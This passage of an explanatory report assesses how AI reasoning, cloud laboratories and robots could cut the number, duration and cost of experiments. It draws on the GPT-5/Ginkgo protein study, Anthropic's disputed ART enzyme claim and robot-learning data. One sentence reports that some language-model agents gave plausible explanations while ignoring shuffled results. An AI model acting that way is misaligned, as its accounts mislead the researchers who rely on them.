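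Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed published measurements of how many experiments active learning saves in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*. Their acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a given result, divided by the number active learning needs. If random choice takes 60 experiments and active learning takes 10, the factor is 6. The median factor in the literature was also 6, but the range was wide. The factor tended to be higher when there were more quantities to adjust. That makes sense, because ten settings for each of two quantities give 100 combinations, while ten for each of five give 100,000, which makes a good combination harder to find at random.

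This is a large saving, not far short of the eightfold cut in experiments per discovery that Amodei's forecast would require in the $1,000 example. But the comparison is often with random choice or a fixed grid, and an experienced chemist would usually do better than either, so the saving over current practice is smaller. Researchers are also more likely to publish comparisons in which their method does better. Most importantly, the saving applies to a search within limits that someone has already set. Finding the best temperature for a known reaction is only one part of a discovery, and active learning does not identify which reaction is worth improving.

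Coley argues that autonomous laboratories should be judged by how much they speed up learning, through faster loops and fewer dead ends, rather than by how many experiments they run. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) divides the waste in such a laboratory into two kinds: it can run too many rounds on low-value experiments, and in each round it can use an expensive measurement where a cheap one would do.

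They propose cutting the number of rounds with a language model that uses the scientific literature and past results to suggest promising regions of the design space and remove designs that the equipment cannot carry out. A second model would cut the cost of each round by estimating an expensive measurement from cheap ones. For example, a quick hardness test on 3D-printed metal parts can often stand in for a tensile test, which pulls a sample until it breaks. The laboratory runs the tensile test only when the model is uncertain of its estimate.

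Suppose, using invented prices, that a hardness test costs $10 and a tensile test costs $200. If every sample gets the hardness test and a model selects a quarter of them for the tensile test, the average cost per sample is $10 + 0.25 × $200, or $60, compared with $200 for giving every sample the tensile test alone. If better choices also halve the number of samples, the total cost falls to 15% of what it was.

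Hur and Lee have not yet measured any such saving. They present a design and plan to compare it with human experts, random search and standard active learning. They warn that hardness is misleading when a part breaks because of hidden pores, which a hardness test can't detect. They also cite Gupta and colleagues (2025), who found that some language-model agents went on choosing the same experiments when the true results were replaced with shuffled ones. An agent's plausible explanations therefore don't show that it is learning from its results. Hur and Lee want to pass the results through a statistical model so that they can check whether feedback has any effect.

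### Cheap tests that predict the wrong thing

As with the hardness test, the usefulness of any cheap test depends on how well it predicts the outcome that matters. Drug researchers call this predictive validity and often express it as a correlation. A correlation of 1 would mean that the test ranks drug candidates exactly as a trial in patients would, and 0 would mean that it gives no information.

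Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a mathematical model of drug discovery to compare better tests with more tests. They wanted to explain why the cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, after inflation, even though laboratory techniques had become enormously more efficient. In their model, most candidate drugs are failures, and the tests have to find the rare successes. Raising the correlation between test results and outcomes in patients by 0.1 could be worth more than screening ten times as many candidates, and in some cases as much as screening 100 times as many.

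In a simplified version, the candidates' true quality and test scores both follow bell curves, and the laboratory picks the candidate with the highest score. The expected top score is about 3.24 standard deviations above average for 1,000 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000. Multiplying that figure by the correlation between test scores and true quality gives the chosen candidate's expected true quality, also in standard deviations above average.

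| Candidates screened | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

Screening ten times as many candidates raises the expected quality from 1.62 to 1.93. Using the better test on the original 1,000 candidates raises it to 1.94. The top score grows very slowly with the number of candidates, while an improvement in the test applies to the whole score. The advantage of improving the test is much greater when the test is poor. Raising its correlation from 0.2 to 0.3 increases expected quality as much as going from 1,000 candidates to about a million.

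This matters for automated laboratories because the experiments that are easiest to automate are often the least like a patient. Suppose a test on human tissue has a correlation of 0.5 and a test on a standard cell line has a correlation of 0.3. The laboratory would need about 40,000 runs of the cell-line test to match 100 runs of the tissue test, so each cell-line run would have to be 400 times cheaper to break even. If robots made the cell-line test ten times cheaper, the laboratory's cost per experiment would fall sharply, but it would still do better to use the tissue test.

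The figures depend on the bell curves, and a laboratory rarely knows its correlations this precisely. It can also run a cheap test first to remove the obvious failures, then a better one on the rest. A computer prediction can serve as the first test, with its own predictive validity. Scientists might gain more from better reasoning by using it to design representative tests than by using it to run more unrepresentative ones.

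### Finding more in existing data

Reasoning can also make an experiment unnecessary if someone has already run it and missed part of the answer. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced what the company regards as an example. Anthropic's biologists asked its AI model, Claude, to search a DNA database for interesting new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

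According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 copies of Claude working as agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. Anthropic says this work would take an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, one of the genes sat beside a row of short, repeating pieces of DNA. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind gene editing. Anthropic named the system ART. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic claims that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the wider system around it.

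Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed how independent the discovery was. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the same interview, he says that he found the enzymes in 2022 and has studied them since, and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. He also says that his group used the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic says its AI found by itself.

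Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript to Claude. He told CNN (via Scripps News) that he is not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and couldn't prove it. He thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. According to The Insider, Anthropic replied that it knows of no earlier publication describing the ART system, that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to them.

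Outsiders can't tell which account is right from what either side has published. Both accounts agree, though, that the evidence for the system was in existing data and that analysis was enough to find it, which is the most important point for how many experiments reasoning can save. If Anthropic is right, AI found in 21 hours something that biologists had overlooked. Mestre suspects that biologists had found it without an autonomous search, which would make the case less informative about AI but wouldn't change the value of the old data.

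The analysis did not reveal what the system does. Anthropic's human scientists did all the laboratory work, and their first experiments suggest that ART might be programmable, as CRISPR is. Its function is still unknown, and other scientists have not yet reviewed the results. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the findings are interesting but do not demonstrate gene editing. In this case, cheap reasoning has given scientists a reason to run new experiments, so the total number may well go up.

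### How long the remaining experiments take

Better predictions and choices reduce the number of experiments, but the remaining ones still take time. How long they take in total depends on how many can run at once. A laboratory with enough incubators can test 1,000 compounds in the same two days as one, but a follow-up test has to wait if its design depends on the first result. Each set of experiments that can run together is a round, and a project takes at least the number of rounds multiplied by the time per round.

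The protein synthesis study by Smith and colleagues at OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks had six rounds. Each reaction was supposed to incubate for 20 hours, so the six rounds needed 120 hours of incubation, or five days. The laboratory processed 480 plates in total. Incubating them one at a time would have taken 400 days.

The whole project took six months, much longer than incubation alone required. Smith and colleagues do not say how much time each step took, but they describe plenty of other work. Between rounds, people bought new ingredients that the AI model had suggested, switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the cell contents. They also tested by hand whether ingredients would dissolve and whether the machines could dispense them accurately. In principle, faster planning, delivery and handling could shorten a project like this by a factor of more than 30 before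 incubation became the limit.

Suppose scientists studying whether a drug slows ageing in mice need three rounds of experiments, one to find a drug that works, one to find the right dose and one to test a combination. Laboratory mice commonly live for two to three years. If each round lasts 2.5 years, plus three months for planning and analysis, the project takes 8.25 years. If AI and robots eliminated the planning and analysis time, it would still take 7.5 years, or 9% less. Adding a thousand mice would make each result more reliable but wouldn't shorten the rounds.

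Most research lies between these two cases. The table applies the formula to typical waiting times, assuming nothing else takes time.

| Experiment | Time per round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Protein synthesis in a tube | 20 hours | 2.5 days |
| Drug screen on cells | 2 days | 6 days |
| Drug stability at raised temperature and humidity | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| Drug stability in normal storage | 1 year | 3 years |
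| Full lifespan of a mouse | about 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Five-year survival of patients | 5 years | 15 years |

The stability figures follow guidelines that drug regulators in many countries share. When a company applies to sell a new drug, regulators generally ask for a year of data from normal storage and six months under harsher conditions. The company can run these tests alongside its clinical trials, so they often add no time to development. They can delay the drug if the company changes the recipe late and has to start the tests again.

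Active learning saves experiments by waiting for results before choosing the next tests, so running fewer experiments can require more rounds. If a laboratory could find a good compound with either 300 tests in one two-day round or 50 tests in ten two-day rounds of five, the second plan would use a sixth of the materials but take 20 days. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) lists both delayed feedback and expensive experiments among the basic difficulties for software that runs a laboratory.

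A laboratory can also spend money to save time. Suppose a project involves three successive choices with ten options each. Testing one choice at a time takes 30 experiments and three rounds, while testing every combination at once takes 1,000 experiments and one round. At $500 per experiment, the faster plan costs $500,000 instead of $15,000, and few laboratories would pay for it. At $10, it costs $10,000 instead of $300, and many might. Cheaper experiments could speed up research even where biology determines how long each round takes. Testing every combination at once doesn't work when a later step needs the physical product of an earlier one. For example, scientists must breed a new strain of mice before they can study how it ages.

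People who expect AI to speed up slow fields usually answer that scientists can измерe a surrogate, something that changes early and predicts the final outcome, instead of waiting for the outcome itself. In ageing research, surrogates include "clocks" that estimate an animal's biological age from chemical marks on its DNA. If a clock responded to a drug within three months, three rounds would take nine months instead of 7.5 years. Scientists can also switch to a species with a shorter life. The roundworm *C. elegans* lives two to three weeks, so a laboratory could fit more than a dozen lifespans into a year.

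Both methods save time but may be worse at predicting what happens in people. A drug might change the clock without changing ageing itself, and a worm lacks many of the organs that fail in old people. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted death. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs against a placebo, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo. Better reasoning could help scientists find more reliable surrogates, but they need long studies to check a surrogate against the real outcome at least once.

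Researchers can sometimes shorten the round without changing the outcome. Harrison, Strong and colleagues (2009) began giving rapamycin to mice that were already 600 days old, and the mice still lived longer than untreated ones. A laboratory that can buy old mice could test a drug this way in well under two years. This only helps with treatments that work late in life.

Adaptive trials offer a similar saving in tests on patients. In a traditional programme, researchers finish one trial, analyse it and then set up the next. In an adaptive trial, they follow rules agreed in advance to drop failing treatments, add new ones or move patients towards the better options while the trial continues. This removes the gaps between rounds and sometimes whole rounds. The British RECOVERY trial of treatments for Covid-19 enrolled its first patients in March 2020 and by June had shown that the steroid dexamethasone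 reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. It was quick partly because a shared set-up let it test several drugs at once, and partly because its main outcome was death within 28 days. If the outcome had been five-year survival, the same design would have saved the same months of organisation, but the researchers would still have had to follow their patients for five years.

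## What an automated experiment costs now

A laboratory that wants to test many combinations at once has to pay for every one of them. Automation makes each one cheaper only if enough of them follow the same procedure and share its set-up cost:

cost per run = set-up cost ÷ number of runs + running cost

If an automation engineer needs 40 hours, at $100 an hour, to get a moderately complex procedure working on a liquid handler, the set-up costs $4,000. That adds 40 cents to each run over 10,000 runs, but $80 to each run over 50, in which case the laboratory might do better to have a person do the work.

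The break-even point, in runs, is the set-up cost divided by what the machine saves on each run. At hypothetical prices of $50 per run by hand and $10 on the machine, the machine saves $40 per run.

| Engineer's time | Set-up cost | Runs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | $4,000 | 100 |
| 4 hours | $400 | 10 |
| 1 hour | $100 | 3 |

Exploratory research often stays manual because scientists keep changing the procedure in response to their latest results. If a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a year but changes the procedure every 50 runs, it spends $80,000 on 20 set-ups to save $40,000 in running costs. Engineers could automate nearly all of these procedures, but it wouldn't be worth the money. This is why well-funded biotechnology companies often own liquid handlers that hardly anyone uses.

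AI could cut set-up time by writing the robot's instructions. Several start-ups sell software that does part of this. With Tetsuwan Scientific's system, for example, a scientist describes an experiment as steps such as mixing and spinning, and the software works out the volumes, plate layout and code. If set-up took one hour instead of 40, the laboratory with 20 procedures would spend $2,000 a year on it, and automation would clearly be worth the money.

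Some evidence suggests that AI can reduce this kind of work. In *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis*, Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4 write all the code for the design stage of an automated search. They did not have to correct the code by hand, and they report that using ChatGPT-4 dramatically reduced coding time. But code that plans experiments is easier to test than code that moves liquids, where a wrong setting wastes materials. Cheaper set-up also doesn't lower running costs, which include materials and the time people spend watching the machine and dealing with its errors.

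### The GPT-5 protein study

The study of cell-free protein synthesis by Smith and colleagues, published in February 2026, describes in unusual detail what an AI model, robots and people each contribute to an automated search. The aim was to make a gram of protein from cheaper ingredients. The test protein glows green, so a plate reader can measure how much a mixture has produced.

OpenAI's GPT-5 worked with Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, which consists of carts that each hold one instrument. Robotic arms and a track move plates between the carts. Each of the six rounds followed the same loop:

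1. GPT-5 designed a set of 384-well plates. Each plate had 78 different mixtures, with four wells for each, and the remaining wells held controls and known amounts of the protein.
2. A checking program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out, for example because it used an ingredient that was not in stock. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the laboratory needed, since some always failed.
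3. The robots filled the wells with 20 millionths of a litre each, incubated the plates and measured the glow.
4. GPT-5 received the results, analysed them, wrote up its reasoning in a notebook and designed the next plates.

GPT-5's part of the loop took about an hour per cycle, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Only two of 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. On one, GPT-5 overfilled the wells to make room for more ingredients. On the other, a unit-conversion error left every well with only two sugars.

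After six months, the best mixture produced protein at $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that Olsen and colleagues had published. The yield was 27% higher, at 3.04 grams per litre instead of 2.39.

These results come from small tubes that people filled by hand after robots had found the most promising mixtures on plates. Reactions in tubes get more oxygen. In the 384-well plates, the $422 mixture yielded 0.29 grams per litre, or about $4,400 a gram. A different mixture, which cost $430 a gram in tubes, yielded 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, or about $1,800 a gram. An automated laboratory would have good reason to choose this mixture, since it yielded nearly three times as much in plates as the published recipe.

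The comparison has other weaknesses. Smith and colleagues took the older recipe's cost and yield from the publication by Olsen's team, so differences between the two laboratories could account for part of the gain. When they tried one of their best mixtures on 12 other proteins, six appeared on a standard gel and a more sensitive test detected nine. Both companies had an interest in a good result, since they paid for the work and employed everyone who did it.

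The number of mixtures the robots tested is also unclear. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates in their results, but 36,000 on more than 580 plates in their discussion. OpenAI used the larger figures in its announcement. Neither the paper nor the announcement explains the difference.

At 78 mixtures per plate, 480 plates have room for 37,440 mixtures. The figure of 36,000 could therefore include repeats, although OpenAI calls all of these mixtures unique. Smith and colleagues also report almost 150,000 measurements. That total fits 480 plates better than 580, because at four wells per mixture, 480 plates would give 149,760 measurements and 580 would give 180,960.

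The extra 100 plates remain unexplained. They are probably not the 96-well plates from the follow-up tests, because SynBioBeta describes all 580 as 384-well plates. Even the smaller figure doesn't quite add up, since the six rounds total 480 plates but only 28,008 mixtures. The 480 figure is still better supported than the 580, because the study breaks it down by round.

### What the model and the people each contributed

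GPT-5 chose most of the ingredients, but people chose the problem, set the limits of the search, and wrote the instructions for the robots. Smith and colleagues kept GPT-5 from writing these instructions so that it would work on biology rather than debugging. The study therefore provides no evidence that AI has lowered the set-up cost of a new procedure.

It does show how much work surrounds an "autonomous" laboratory. The list of contributions includes eight people who prepared, loaded and unloaded materials or did experiments by hand, eight who made cell extract, five who prepared stock solutions and six who monitored the laboratory remotely. Some did more than one job. In the first round, measurements of the same mixture on the same plate sometimes varied by more than 40%. Staff diluted some ingredients and changed others so the machines could dispense them accurately, which reduced the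 typical variation to 17%.

The biggest improvement came in the fourth of the six rounds, when the team gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed data and the paper by Olsen's team, whose record it was trying to beat. That round was also the first to use the new DNA template and the improved cell extract. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that these simultaneous changes make it hard to say what caused the improvement.

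Michael Jewett, who leads the laboratory behind the older recipe, called the new one "broadly similar" to his own and said it was difficult to know how much his team's paper had helped (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). Buntz also reports that GPT-5 had suggested replacing some expensive building blocks of RNA with cheaper ones before it saw the paper. This is the best evidence in the model's favour, because that change was central to Jewett's own saving.

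The costs per litre give another way to divide the credit. They follow from the published costs per gram and yields:

| | Published recipe | Cheapest new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Cell extract and DNA, per litre | about $1,530 | about $1,200 |
| Other ingredients, per litre | about $140 | about $80 |
| All ingredients, per litre | $1,676 | about $1,280 |
| Protein, grams per litre | 2.39 | 3.04 |
| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |

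Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the published recipe, and more than four-fifths of the saving per litre came from using less of them. But the study's standard procedure fixed both amounts, and GPT-5 chose what went into the remaining volume. Unless noted otherwise, every well contained 25% extract, compared with 30% in the published recipe, and a little over half as much DNA as that recipe. All six of the best recipes contain exactly these amounts.

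If the new recipe had used the published amounts of extract and DNA and given the same yield, it would have cost about $530 a gram, which is 24% less than the published recipe rather than 40% less. This calculation may slightly understate GPT-5's contribution, since its choice of the other ingredients probably helped keep the yield high with less extract. Still, the cost reduction came from the whole system of people, robots and model.

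Olsen and colleagues had found their recipe among just over 1,200 mixtures, as they report in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*. GPT-5 and the robots tested more than 20 times as many. The model also proposed several enzymes that might have regenerated expensive ingredients, but most were not for sale and so could not be tested.

### Ingredients, staff and overheads

The $422 covers only the ingredients of the reaction. Buntz (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments* that it leaves out the robots, the staff and the building. Smith and colleagues used the same ingredient prices as Olsen's team to make the comparison fair, so $422 is not what Ginkgo itself spent.

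It is also far below what a customer pays. Ginkgo Bioworks' *CFPS Economy kit* contains the mix that came out of the project. The company advertises it at $90, in sizes of 1, 10 and 100 millilitres, with a yield of over 1 gram of protein per litre. If $90 buys the smallest kit, which makes about a thousandth of a gram, the customer pays as much as $90,000 a gram. The price has to cover manufacturing in small packs, quality control, selling and presumably profit.

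The amount automation can save depends on the share of a laboratory's budget spent on things it replaces. In the US government's Higher Education Research and Development Survey, salaries and benefits make up a little over two-fifths of university research spending, overheads such as buildings and administration roughly a quarter, and large equipment a few per cent. The remaining 30% or so covers everything else, including materials, travel and payments to partner institutions. The survey covers all subjects, so a biology laboratory could spend a larger or smaller share on materials.

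Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, describes a much more lopsided budget in *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He says that people, space and equipment account for 95% of the cost of research, and that automation is shifting the budget to 90% reagents. If a $100 experiment uses $5 of reagents today, and that $5 became 90% of the budget, the experiment would cost about $5.60 and the same money would buy about 18 times as many experiments. Kelly himself claims a tenfold gain in data per dollar. He sells automated laboratories, and the university survey neither confirms nor rules out his 95% figure.

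OpenWetWare's *Cell-Free Circuit Breadboard Cost Estimate* suggests a smaller gain for an older cell-free mix that scientists prepared by hand. The materials for a typical reaction cost 12.6 cents, and the labour of preparing them brings the total to 31.7 cents. Labour is 60% of the cost, so making it free would allow 2.5 times as many reactions for the same money. The estimate leaves out equipment, buildings and the time it takes to run the reactions, so the full saving from automation could be larger.

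Smith and colleagues state that reagents and consumables, not personnel, dominate experimental costs in autonomous laboratories, but their own study fits this claim poorly. Its test reactions, on 480 plates, total about three litres. At the published recipe's $1,676 a litre, the ingredients would have cost around $5,000. They probably cost more, because many early mixtures used more expensive ingredients, and the plates and other consumables are extra. But $5,000 pays for only 50 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, and dozens of people worked on the project.

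Their claim makes more sense for a laboratory that repeats a finished procedure thousands of times and no longer needs most of those people. It also depends on the source of the reagents, which can be a small part of an experiment's cost if the laboratory makes them, but the dominant part of the same experiment's cost if it buys them in small packs. At $90 a millilitre, three litres of kit would cost about $270,000 before any bulk discount.

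### What machines and access cost

A liquid handler from Hamilton, a major manufacturer, costs roughly $40,000 to $100,000, and the company charges $3,500 to $5,000 for a training course. A UR5, a robotic arm that laboratories often use to move plates, costs about $25,000 to $35,000, excluding the cost of adding grippers and connecting it to other instruments.

Pilon (2026) reports that high-end self-driving laboratories for chemistry often cost more than $100,000, not including the instruments that analyse the products. Pilon calls existing systems prohibitively expensive and lists another barrier, the expertise in hardware, software, chemistry and data science needed to build and run one.

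A laboratory that needs an instrument only occasionally can rent time on one. *Rates for Genomics and Spatial Biology Services*, published by Seattle Children's, gives prices from April 2026 for the research institute's own scientists. A day on a CosMx, a machine that maps gene activity in thin slices of tissue, costs $386.25. Preparing one slide costs another $386.25, or twice that for the most detailed version. A scientist who needs one slide and one day therefore pays at least $772.50. A cheaper instrument would not reduce the preparation charge, which is at least half of the total.

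Remote access has become much cheaper, at least for simple tests. In March 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened its Cloud Lab, which has more than 70 instruments and takes orders through a web browser. Scientific American gives a starting price of $39 per run. According to Open Enzyme's *Ginkgo Cloud Lab* (2026), Ginkgo's automated sales agent told a prospective customer in May that this would buy a test of whether a DNA sequence of up to 1,800 letters produces a protein, with results in about five to ten days. Open Enzyme had not placed an order to confirm the offer.

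At that price, the money needed to buy a liquid handler would buy between 1,000 and 2,600 runs, and the customer would not need an engineer. A small group could check 96 protein designs for $3,744. But Ginkgo has not published what a run costs it, and the $39 price may be below cost if the company is trying to attract its first customers. The test also shows only whether a design produces a protein, so a researcher still has to find out whether the protein does its job.

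### Why cloud laboratories might be cheaper

The same break-even formula shows why sharing a laboratory can save money. A $100,000 liquid handler that lasts five years costs $20,000 a year. That is $100 a plate for a research group that runs 200 plates a year, but $4 a plate for a cloud laboratory that runs 5,000. Set-up costs are spread in the same way when many customers use one procedure.

Sharing also allows batching, or processing many customers' samples in one run. A DNA sequencer, for example, uses a disposable part called a flow cell, and the cost per sample is lowest when a large flow cell is full. A single group would have to wait weeks to fill one or pay for space it didn't use.

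A busy laboratory can also make its own reagents. Suppose an enzyme costs $2 per reaction from a supplier, while making a batch in-house costs $5,000 plus 10 cents per reaction. The laboratory breaks even after about 2,600 reactions. A group that runs 500 a year is better off buying the enzyme, but a cloud laboratory that runs 50,000 would save $90,000 a year by making it. Real savings can be larger. Researchers who made their own cell-free mix estimated that its materials cost about 98% less than commercial kits, although preparing everything took five days.

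Keoni Gandall, who founded the laboratory-robot company Trilobio, makes this case in his essay "Synbio25". His example is making plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use to put genes into cells. He calculates that a laboratory could more than halve the cost by producing its own enzymes and cells and always using the largest sequencing flow cells. Lower prices would attract more customers, whose orders would keep the machines busier and justify making still more reagents in-house.

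That cycle has a limit. As the number of runs grows, the set-up cost per run approaches zero, leaving only the running cost. Going from 50 to 5,000 runs cuts a $4,000 set-up cost from $80 to 80 cents per run, but going from 5,000 to 500,000 saves only another 79 cents. To save much more after that, the laboratory has to find cheaper materials or use less of them. Biologists would welcome a halving of plasmid costs, but the price of AI reasoning has recently fallen by more than half every year.

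### The record so far

Cloud laboratories have existed for more than a decade without taking over much research. Max Hodak founded Transcriptic in 2012. The company later merged with 3Scan, which automated microscopy, to become Strateos, and folded in 2023. Emerald Cloud Lab started two years after Transcriptic and has survived, with about 170 employees. New customers have to contact the company before they can order an experiment.

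Poor hardware does not seem to be the main reason for these difficulties, because laboratory machines have changed little since then. Gandall writes that a Transcriptic customer had to buy an enzyme from a supplier, ship it to the facility, pay to have it moved into tubes that the robots could handle, and then program the rest of the procedure. After all that, the customer might as well have done the experiment themselves. When something went wrong, the customer could not easily tell from a distance whether their instructions or Transcriptic's equipment was at fault.

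Transcriptic also tried to offer almost any experiment to anyone. This weakened the economic case for sharing, because customers with different procedures need separate set-ups, and the laboratory can't combine their samples. Plasmidsaurus, a sequencing company, instead started with one service, reading the DNA of plasmids that customers send in by post. Every sample goes through nearly the same process, and the customer has nothing to program. The company has become the dominant provider of that service and has since added others.

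The way universities organise research is another obstacle. Each professor typically runs a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies, and neighbouring groups may each buy small bottles of the same reagent when one large bottle would cost half as much. Students and junior researchers are relatively cheap labour, and a group that already has people and a bench saves little money by outsourcing a single experiment. Many scientists also prefer to do the work themselves so that they know exactly how it was done.

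Ginkgo's Cloud Lab falls between the two models. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo Cloud Lab* lists standard services such as making, purifying and measuring proteins, and customers can also build a procedure from ready-made modules. Standard services let the company spread its set-up costs over many orders. The modules are a test of whether it can serve exploratory research without paying an engineer for every new request.

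The US Department of Energy is paying for an automated laboratory with 97 of Ginkgo's robots at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State. The new laboratory should be running by 2030. In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, Kelly compares his own laboratory's level of automation to that of Waymo's driverless cars five years ago. Those cars worked well on streets that Waymo had mapped in advance, and Ginkgo's robots likewise run procedures that its staff have prepared.

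## Whether robots can do the handwork of a laboratory

Ginkgo's robots depend on people to prepare each procedure and fix problems. To replace those people, a robot would have to recover when something goes wrong and carry out unfamiliar procedures from a written description or a video.

A well-adjusted liquid handler already repeats a fixed motion more consistently than a person. Such machines can recover only from simple errors. One may detect that it has failed to pick up a pipette tip and try again, but it will usually stop and wait for a technician if a plate jams. No published test shows a robot reliably completing laboratory work from an ordinary protocol or a video of a technician. In the closest attempts, from 2026, people either taught the robot the movements it lacked or had it perform only one short movement, such as uncapping a bottle.

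### From images and instructions to movement

Robot foundation models could supply the missing abilities. The electronics company Xiaomi describes a typical one in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). It controls a robot in a loop:

1. Cameras photograph the scene, and a person gives an instruction, such as to put away some shoes.
2. A vision-language model, which has already learned from large numbers of pictures and texts, converts both into numbers that represent the objects and the goal.
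3. A smaller network combines these numbers with the current position of the robot's joints. It starts from random movements and corrects them in five steps until they form a plausible short sequence.
4. The robot carries out the movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again.

The smaller network learns by imitation. Training adjusts it until its movements in many recorded situations resemble those a person made. Nobody enters coordinates, so the robot can handle a tube that stands slightly to the left of its usual place.

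Language models learn from text that people wrote for other reasons. But hardly anyone records the exact movements of their hands while opening a bottle, so robot developers have to record their own training data. They usually do this by teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through the task, often with virtual-reality equipment. This is slow, ties up a robot, and tends to produce many similar recordings from a few places.

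Xiaomi avoided part of the problem by giving people handheld grippers with cameras, which they could use in homes, offices and factories without a robot. It collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings this way, about as many hours as 50 people work in a year of full-time employment. It then needed about 10,000 more hours, mostly from robots, to adapt the model to robot arms and ordinary instructions.

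Laboratory recordings are even scarcer. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that the large public collections were recorded mostly in homes and on tabletops and rarely include pipettes or centrifuges. Recording in a real laboratory also takes specialised instruments, expert supervision and safety procedures. *Pipette* (2026) lists small targets and cramped workspaces as further difficulties.

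Ren and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 simulated laboratories and trained their model largely on simulated work. This is cheap, but the simulation leaves out some of the physics. When a simulated robot pours successfully, the software moves a coloured shape from one vessel to the other. A robot can learn where to hold a beaker this way, but not how a thick liquid clings to the glass.

### What more data buys

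Xiaomi trained versions of the model on different amounts of its gripper recordings and tested them on four household tasks in unfamiliar rooms. The robot succeeded 26% of the time with none of these recordings, 53% with about 2,500 hours, 69% with 10,000 hours, and 75% with 20,000 hours. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) also reports steady improvement between 3,000 and 20,000 hours, on three types of robot.

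These results are encouraging but still far from the reliability a laboratory needs. The last doubling of Xiaomi's data cut the failure rate from 31% to 25%, or by about a fifth. If every further doubling did the same, reaching 1% would take 15 more doublings, or over 600 million hours of recordings. This is a crude projection from one interval, and better methods could change the rate, but it suggests that more data alone won't be enough.

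*Teach and Grow* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as showing that robots' performance improves roughly as a power law with the amount of data, and that recordings of new objects and places often help more than further recordings of the same ones. But *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes scaling laws in robotics as largely an open question because good data are scarce.

Precision is expensive to learn. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robots to push a peg into a hole and varied the gap around it. They found that the number of demonstrations *N* needed for a given success rate followed

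log *N* = *m*/(*P* − *c*) + *n*

where *P* is the gap, *m* and *n* are constants, and *c* is the finest gap the system can manage. In the peg task *c* was 2.35 millimetres. Their curve implies that halving the gap from 10 to 5 millimetres takes about eight times as many demonstrations for 50% success, and near the limit the number grows without bound. The wells of a 384-well plate are less than 4 millimetres wide. The limit belongs to the whole system, though, and better sensors or better demonstrations lower it. A conventional liquid handler avoids the problem entirely because an engineer has already given it the position of every well.

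### Epoch AI's assessment

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026, for Epoch AI) assesses what autonomous robots could do in February 2026. It covers 14 industrial, household and navigation tasks, chosen for their economic importance, the usefulness of the skills in other jobs, and the amount of evidence available. For each task, it considers the best robot of any shape.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
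|---|---|
| Commercial production | Picking varied warehouse items; underwater navigation |
| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in research settings | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling furniture; cooking simple meals |

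Robots succeeded most often where a company could arrange the surroundings for them. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time. One company's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence averaged about 52% on a set of harder tasks that included using a key.

Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain do not consider this the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. That is 140 hours a week, 3.5 times as many as a person who works 40, so a robot that is 10 times slower would still do less than one person's work. Prices ran from $13,500 for a small humanoid to perhaps $500,000 for a machine that unloads containers.

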